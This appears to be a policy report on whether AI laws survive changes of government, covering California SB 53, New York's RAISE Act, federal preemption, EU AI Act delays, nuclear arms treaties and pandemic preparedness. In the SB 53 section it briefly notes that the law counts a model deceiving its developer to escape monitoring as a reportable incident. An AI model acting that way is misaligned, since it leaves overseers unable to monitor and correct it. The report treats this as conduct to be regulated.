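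### What California kept

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection backed a version that would have created a dedicated state regulator and required outside audits from 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

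SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53*, requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The large developers must follow their framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

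The law sets no minimum safety standard. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. If thieves copy a model's weights, however, the developer has to report the theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe, when the state can do little with the information. The definition handles deception better, because a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

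Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident to meet opponents' objections, according to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Late amendments also weakened the bill's whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These protections now exclude contractors and cover only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

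These concessions did not win over more state senators. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 but approved the final one 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The concessions probably mattered more to Newsom, who had already vetoed one bill.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, then proposed replacing it with nearly the exact wording of SB 53. The sponsors resisted, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists what each side got. The sponsors' biggest concession was dropping a ban on releasing unsafe models. They also gave up a threshold based on a developer's spending on computation, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese companies with little revenue. Legislators had already removed outside audits from the bill,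 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the rewrite, which repealed the first version before any of it had taken effect. The new version applies from January 1, 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

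New York's final law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has happened. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because nobody judges whether the model is safe.

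A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The companies will pay for it, so a future governor would save little by closing the office. The office can also write new rules without the legislature's approval, which helps it keep up with the technology but would let a hostile governor's appointees relax those rules just as easily. In both states, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the main duties. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who disliked the law could not order the lawsuits to stop.

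Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. States can evidently copy each other quickly, but New York and Illinois copied the version of California's law that was left after the industry objected.

### Three federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Such budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate but must concern money, so the Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband grants. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

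State laws were less safe from preemption than that vote suggests. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the same order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and he threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. But only Congress or a court can override a state law.

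In August 2026 the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to the lack of irreparable harm and to xAI's three-month wait to sue after the law passed. The ruling, which xAI has appealed, therefore leaves open whether the ban violates freedom of speech.

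SB 53 could face a similar challenge because it requires companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, which required social media companies to explain how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Reports on whether a model can help build a weapon are more factual than those explanations, so the state would have a stronger case. DWT called the California and New York laws possible "prime targets". SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advised California on how to carry it out.

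A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states more in return for limiting their powers. It would have barred them for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like California's. The draft also included auditing standards, which both California and New York had dropped, and fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that broke the rules for a month could have owed $30 million. In California, a single violation can bring a fine of $1 million.

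State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards, according to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call quotes. That would have protected the law against a hostile president, who could tell the Justice Department to ignore violations but has no authority over New York's attorney general.

Safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" and objected that it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The three-year limit reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If the draft had become law in early 2027, the states would have regained their powers in early 2030, but in three years better algorithms can cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by a factor of 27, even at the slowest rate Barnett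 cites.

Congress had not passed the draft when voters went to the polls in November.

### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, after flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests, but Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

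Trahan plans bills on testing and liability, and Democrats have also announced bills to shield consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, has named this as a priority, according to Claims Journal. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver.

Democrats don't have the votes to pass a federal AI law without Republicans. With 54 senators, they need six Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory AI rules and can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto would take about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment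 bank Raymond James, nevertheless thinks that people underestimate the chance of a law. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass each year, as supporters of the chip controls have tried to do with the defence bill.

Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. In October, senior Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and any unintended actions by their AI tools. From January, they can subpoena the companies for answers. But hearings don't impose duties on developers, and the next majority can end them.

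The elections also protected the state laws temporarily, because Congress cannot override them from January 2027 until January 2029 unless Democrats in both chambers agree. Democrats will probably demand federal safety duties in return, and Trump will probably demand preemption before he signs any such duties into law. A federal law before 2029 is therefore likely to be a bargain like the Obernolte–Trahan one, if Congress passes one at all. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a federal standard as possible.

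A party that won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2028 could again try to preempt state AI laws through a budget bill, without votes from the other party. It would still have to persuade its own senators, which Cruz failed to do in 2025.

### Delays to the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how a law can be delayed without being repealed. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Elections that June moved the Parliament to the right, and the next European Commission, the EU's executive, promised lighter regulation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI harms, which it could do by itself. The AI Act was already law, so changing it would take a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least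 65 percent of the EU's population.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but officials had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, and large European companies had lobbied for a delay. Parliament backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, and its negotiators settled the terms with the member governments in May. The rules now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The same deal made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

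The postponement received more votes than the AI Act itself had, because people who support a law can also vote to delay it. By the measure Freitas-Groff used for American referendums, the Act has fully survived. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for its protection, and the same kind of majority could postpone it again.

The delay did not affect frontier models. Since August 2025 developers have had to test their most capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They also have to reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that these rules cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet these requirements,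 though Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
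| Can the regulator order an unsafe model off the market? | No | No | Yes |

Repealing the EU's AI law would be difficult. The 27 member governments face elections at different times, so no single election can replace most of them. Only the Commission can propose a repeal, and a few large countries could block it.

### How much protection overlapping laws give

Having several laws protects against reversal only if no single event would end them all. Suppose California and New York each have an 80 percent chance of keeping their laws until 2036, and Congress has a 30 percent chance of overriding both. The chance that at least one stays in force is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 67 percent. Adding a third state with the same odds would raise this only to 69 percent, because an act of Congress would override all three. Adding a European law with an 80 percent chance of survival instead would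 raise it to 93 percent.

These figures are invented, but they show why the European law adds more protection than another state law would. Still, European decisions are not fully independent of American ones. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, and a frontier developer that wants a weaker law will lobby in both Brussels and Washington.

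Companies may also keep following a repealed law because another law requires nearly the same thing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the remaining law is European. A developer that must write a safety framework for New York saves almost nothing by withdrawing the one it wrote for California. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul presented her law as forming a "unified benchmark" with California's. Similarly, a developer that has tested a model for European regulators already has the results when an American official asks for them.

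Rules about release are different, since a company can obey them in one place and ignore them elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images from release in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but released it in other countries. If the European Union ordered a dangerous model off its market, the developer could still sell it in Texas. If the developer had published the weights, Europeans could copy them from abroad.

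California and New York have also prepared for changes to federal rules on incident reporting. Each state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. If a later administration weakens the federal rule, the state must withdraw that permission, and developers must report to the state again. This works only if Congress has not overridden the state laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but its text would not prevent it from applying again once the preemption expired.

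Weak enforcement is a more immediate problem than repeal. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The European Commission can fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, but it has had that power only since August 2026. California has at least begun to investigate. On September 29, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). One of the incidents involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

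On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several stricter bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects one of them, AB 1, to pass in roughly its current form and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Another, SB 27, would limit how much of their computing power companies could use for AI research and let the state cap how fast their models improve. Such a law would do far more to slow dangerous development than a duty to publish documents, and it would give companies a much stronger reason to ask Congress to preempt state law.

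## Nuclear treaties and the halt in nuclear testing

AI laws are too young to show what happens when successive governments inherit a policy. Nuclear policy has a much longer record, and people who want an international agreement on AI often use it as a model. Since 1972 the United States has joined and left arms treaties with Moscow, negotiated and abandoned a deal with Iran, and paid to dismantle Soviet weapons. It has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. That halt has lasted longer than any of the three main treaties with Moscow that have ended this century, although the Senate refused to make it binding and no American law has required it since 1998.

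### Three treaties with Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might strike first if it could shoot down the few missiles that survived the attack, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. New START, agreed in 2010, capped the long-range weapons that the United States and Russia each kept ready for use.

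| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Defences against long-range missiles | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers |
| Senate vote | 88–2 | 93–5 | 71–26 |
| In force | October 1972 to June 2002 | June 1988 to August 2019 | February 2011 to February 2026 |
| Planned length | Unlimited | Unlimited | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
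| Notice needed to leave | Six months | Six months | Three months |

All three treaties had nearly the same exit clause. A country could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. Nobody could reject the explanation, so in practice a country only had to give written notice a few months ahead.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, eleven months after taking office, that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He had campaigned for missile defences, and he argued that terrorists and hostile states might soon threaten the country with missiles the treaty did not allow it to defend against. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. His Democratic predecessor, Bill Clinton, had also considered a national missile defence, but wanted Russia to agree to amend the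 treaty first. In 1999 the Senate had voted 97 to 3 for a law committing the country to build one as soon as the technology was ready. Bush's election decided when and how the treaty ended, but support for it had already been weakening in both parties. Thirty-two members of the House sued Bush for leaving without consulting Congress, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

The INF Treaty ended mainly because Russia had broken it. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection, which ended in 2001 as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and years of talks failed to resolve the dispute. Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 with the support of America's NATO allies. He also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many of the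 banned missiles as it liked. A Democratic president might have waited longer, but Joe Biden did not try to revive the treaty, and in 2024 he agreed to station ground-launched missiles in Germany that it would have banned.

Congress has tried to slow withdrawals from treaties. In December 2019 it required the administration to inform lawmakers 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, under which the United States, Russia and more than 30 other countries flew unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Trump's officials considered the requirement unconstitutional and ignored it. They gave notice in May 2020, and the withdrawal took effect that November, after Trump had lost the election. Biden decided against rejoining, and Russia left as well.

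In 2023 Congress went further with NATO and barred presidents from leaving the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested that law. A similar clause in the law implementing an AI treaty would at least make a sudden exit legally risky, though a court might refuse to enforce it.

### The end of New START

Unlike the older treaties, which continued by default, New START would expire unless it was extended. Its first ten years ran out on February 5, 2021, sixteen days after Biden became president. The first Trump administration had held out for a broader deal that included China, but Biden agreed to the full five-year extension, which needed no Senate vote. In this case, the change of party saved a treaty that might well have ended if Trump had stayed in office.

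In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would "suspend participation" in the treaty, citing Western efforts to defeat it in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

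In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, Trump wrote that the two countries should instead negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But ten days later, apparently in response to a question about such a deal, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

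No replacement has followed. In September 2026 the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that they announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller.

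Responsibility for the treaty's end is therefore mixed. Another American president might have accepted Putin's offer, but would have had no inspectors in Russia to check that it was complying. The caps were also easy to undo, because both countries have warheads in reserve that they could load onto existing missiles. The INF Treaty was harder to undo because it required missiles to be destroyed, and a country that wanted them back had to build new ones.

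### The Iran deal

Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment because a treaty had no chance in a Republican Senate. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union also took part. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also accepted close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

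Most members of Congress opposed the Iran nuclear deal from the start. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". That September, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to move ahead with a resolution against it, two short of the 60 they needed.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the main limits would expire after 10 or 15 years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He had campaigned on leaving the deal, and this is the clearest case here of an agreement that ended because of an election.

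Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one at a time. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Biden wanted to restore the deal, but Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and he had no legal way to give one. The talks failed over this and other disputes. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and that month American bombers attacked its enrichment sites.

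Making the Iran deal a treaty would not have stopped Trump from leaving it, since he left the INF Treaty the following year. But to win 67 votes in 2015, Obama would have needed at least 21 Republican senators even if every Democrat had backed him. With that support, the deal would have been much more awkward for a Republican candidate to campaign against. The lack of Senate approval was probably more a sign that half the political system had never accepted the deal than a cause of its collapse.

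The Iran deal also had some of the strictest inspections that any country has accepted, but they did not save it. Inspectors can show whether a partner is keeping its promises, but a president who dislikes the terms can still withdraw. Good evidence of cheating hastened the end of the INF Treaty. Verification still matters, because a treaty that only one side obeys has little value, and senators probably would not have approved the INF Treaty or New START without it. Being able to verify an AI agreement would therefore do more to help governments sign it than to bind their successors to it.

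### How the testing halt began

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Days later, Congress limited testing through an amendment to a spending bill by Senators Mark Hatfield, a Republican, and James Exon and George Mitchell, both Democrats. President George H. W. Bush disliked the limits, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it a month before an election.

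The amendment stopped tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to check weapon safety, until September 30, 1996. After that it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Clinton conducted none of the 15 tests. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, so the ban lapsed after less than two years.

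President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Ratification required 67 votes in favour. The treaty has never come into force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so and Russia, also one of the 44, has revoked its ratification.

Since the Senate vote, the White House has changed parties in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the halt, as did Trump in his first term. The halt continued by default, because a president who wanted to test would have had to find money, prepare a site and defend the decision. A pause in AI development would be harder to sustain, because companies keep building unless officials stop them.

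### What kept it going

Inertia alone cannot explain the halt in testing, because the armed forces had to be sure that their weapons still worked. Since 1993 the government has checked the weapons without exploding any, through a programme called stockpile stewardship. In one kind of experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to shock amounts of plutonium too small to start a bomb's self-sustaining chain reaction. They then use supercomputers to compare the measurements with data from old nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor. The laboratories had done 34 such experiments between the start of the halt and May 2024. Their directors also assess the weapons every year.

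The substitute also changed what the laboratories wanted. They might have fought a ban that took away their most important work, but the new programme gave them computers, staff and a steady budget. For 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, requested $4.2 billion for the research that includes these experiments, $1.1 billion more than the year before. This looks like the policy feedback that Freitas-Groff did not find in state referendums.

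Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation operates a worldwide network of around 300 monitoring stations that pick up vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, so no government could expect to hide a large explosion. Kimball (2026), who supports the treaty, concedes in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that very small explosions are harder to detect, because inspectors can visit a suspected site only once the treaty takes effect. A country can also "decouple" a test by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, which muffles the shock wave.

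The halt also favours the United States, which carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, against 715 by the Soviet Union and about 45 by China, and so has the most data to check its simulations against. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that new American tests would give Russia and China an excuse to catch up. Testing also has little domestic support outside a small group of specialists. In a 2024 survey cited by the Arms Control Association, 75 percent of Americans supported the worldwide halt. According to CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, the government has awarded $2.6 billion since 1990 to more than 41,000 people, many of them in western states, under a radiation exposure compensation law.

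It is hard to think of anything that could replace AI development during a pause as well as simulations replaced nuclear testing. The laboratories wanted to know whether existing weapons worked, and they could largely find out from simulations. AI companies want more capable systems, which a pause would prevent them from building. They could still earn money from their existing models, which might soften their opposition but would not give them a reason to defend the pause as the laboratories defended the halt in testing.

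### Trump's call to resume testing

On October 29, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) recounts that Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither test had involved a nuclear explosion. It was unclear whether Trump meant missile tests, laboratory experiments or nuclear explosions.

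Trump's own officials tried to settle on the mildest interpretation of his statement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News he thought the president meant "systems tests". CNN reported that Wright, the head of the NNSA and laboratory officials planned to talk the White House out of explosive tests. But when asked on television about underground explosions, Trump said the United States would test "like other countries do, yes", according to The Washington Times (2025).

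In February 2026 the administration gave a clearer reason for the order to resume nuclear testing. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret, decoupled test on June 22, 2020. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes DiNanno as explaining that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' promises. Both governments deny the tests.

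The public evidence is thin. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.76 event near China's test site, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, and Yeaw said it could correspond to a 10-ton nuclear explosion. That yield is less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. DiNanno later told senators that Chinese tests were "in the hundreds of tons". The two figures are compatible because decoupling can make an explosion look up to about 70 times smaller. But Kimball says neither the treaty organisation nor independent scientists found conclusive evidence of a nuclear explosion in the data.

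Preparations have continued without a public decision. The NNSA told staff in a February 11 memo to "execute the President's directive" on testing (Arms Control Association, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*), and Kimball reports a target of the end of 2028. In March DiNanno testified that officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions (Landay and Lewis, 2026, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). Yeaw was still defending the preparations in August (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On September 30 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting other countries' decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). A year after Trump's post, the United States had not announced a nuclear test.

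Part of the reason is that testing takes a long time to restart. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. Counted from Trump's post, that period ends between October 2027 and October 2028, shortly before his term ends in January 2029. A president who waited until the third year in office might therefore leave the test to a successor, who could cancel it. But a president could shorten the delay by declaring a national emergency and waiving environmental and safety rules. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that these rules caused more of the delay than technical work did.

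Members of Congress introduced bills to block testing within days of Trump's post. In June 2026 Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, proposed an amendment under which Congress would vote on whether to approve an explosive test (House Rules Committee, 2026). Requiring approval would be a stronger check than the 30-day review proposed for chip exports. For now, the halt depends mostly on officials who do not want to test and a president who has not insisted on it. If a clear Chinese or Russian test were discovered, that might not be enough to keep the halt in place, whichever party held the White House.

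### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

As the Soviet Union fell apart in late 1991, it had close to 30,000 nuclear weapons, some of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed spending up to $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and destroy them. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8.

Over the next two decades the Nunn–Lugar programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and destroyed more than 900 long-range missiles, along with submarines, bombers and chemical weapons. It also helped the three other republics give up all their nuclear weapons. Under a separate 1993 agreement, the United States bought reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The fuel came to supply about a tenth of American electricity, so power companies had an interest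 in disarmament too.

The programme needed new money from Congress every year, which is normally a weakness. House Republicans held up funds for a chemical weapons plant around 2000, and George W. Bush's administration reviewed the whole effort in 2001 before deciding to continue it. It helped that each party had a respected senator who treated the programme as his own project, and that much of the money went to American contractors. The results were also easy to count, so officials could report every year how many missiles they had cut up.

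Each year's work was also permanent, because a later government could stop paying but could not bring back a missile that workers had already cut up. Lowande and Poznansky found the same advantage in executive orders whose outcomes are hard to reverse.

Moscow ended the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia. In October 2012 the Russian government said it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. It had more money than in the 1990s and less patience with American inspectors at its military sites. The agreement expired in June 2013 and was replaced by a narrower one. After annexing Crimea, Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation. Lugar had lost his party's primary in 2012, but Congress was still funding the programme, which continued in other countries. In 2014 it helped destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons.

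Of the main agreements with Moscow and Tehran that have ended, only the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal ended mainly because Americans elected a president who opposed them. Russian conduct was the main reason the INF Treaty and Nunn–Lugar's work in Russia ended, and it badly weakened New START. Estimates that count only American elections therefore leave out a large risk for any agreement between rivals. Suppose a new party in the White House has a 10 percent chance of dropping an agreement, and the agreement therefore has an 89 percent chance of lasting through two elections. If the other country also has a 20 percent chance of breaking or leaving the agreement in each term, its chance of lasting falls to 57 percent.

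## Pandemic preparedness and pauses on risky virus research

The halt in nuclear testing has lasted for decades with little legal support, whereas the White House pandemic office, which Congress created by statute in 2022, had no staff by mid-2025. Severe pandemics, like AI catastrophes, are rare enough that any one president can hope to leave office before one happens. Covid-19 also provides evidence about whether a disaster will persuade both parties to act, as many people who worry about AI hope.

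### The White House office

The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, got its first health security office in 1998, under Bill Clinton. George W. Bush's administration closed it in early 2001, then appointed a biodefence team after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. Barack Obama's White House merged that team into other offices in 2009, then created a new directorate after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018 Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, broke up the directorate and moved its work into an office that also dealt with weapons proliferation. A former head of the merged office has argued that the work continued there. Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021.

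Presidents of both parties had closed the White House pandemic office in quiet years and rebuilt it after a scare. Congress tried to end this cycle in December 2022 with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). The Biden administration described the new office as a permanent part of the president's staff when setting it up, MeriTalk reported.

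At its height, the office had between 15 and about 20 people, depending on the account. Its staff held regular meetings between agencies on bird flu and wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Time reported that more than half of the 18 staff were due to leave at the January 2025 handover. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity expert the Trump administration had chosen to lead the office, resigned that summer. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office then stood empty until July 2026, when the administration sent Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run it alone. By then, an Ebola outbreak in Congo was on course to become the largest ever recorded.

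The White House said that three of its councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, so the work may have continued while the office was empty. But the law had not secured the dedicated staff that Congress wanted to keep in place after an election. It is hard to see who could sue to have the office staffed, and an AI office in the White House would be just as easy to leave empty.

The playbook survived after the people who wrote it left. Staff passed it to the NSC as the office emptied, and one former official told NOTUS that the administration seemed to have consulted it.

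### The preparedness law and its money

The main American law on pandemic preparedness is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, traces it to the attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Fear of a bird flu pandemic in 2005 also played a part. PAHPA created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to finish developing vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies, and buys the results. The biotech trade association BIO points out that treatments for anthrax or plague have little or no commercial market. Its members therefore have a strong interest in BARDA.

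Renewing the law used to draw little opposition. In 2013 the House voted 370 to 28 and the Senate agreed unanimously, according to the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank. In January 2019 the House passed an early version of the next renewal by 401 votes to 17, and both chambers later approved the final text by voice vote. Even then, Congress let the previous version expire on September 30, 2018, more than eight months before the House sent the new one to Trump, according to BioCentury's *Emergency preparedness bill heads to president* (2019).

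The renewal due in 2023 has still not passed. That July a House committee approved its version on party lines, while a Senate committee approved a different one by 17 votes to 3, according to AAMC, which represents American medical schools. Democrats wanted the law to give the FDA more power over drug shortages. Republicans distrusted the agency after the pandemic and refused, Axios (2024) reported. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, objected to renewing the programme without changes because of how the government had handled Covid and promoted vaccines.

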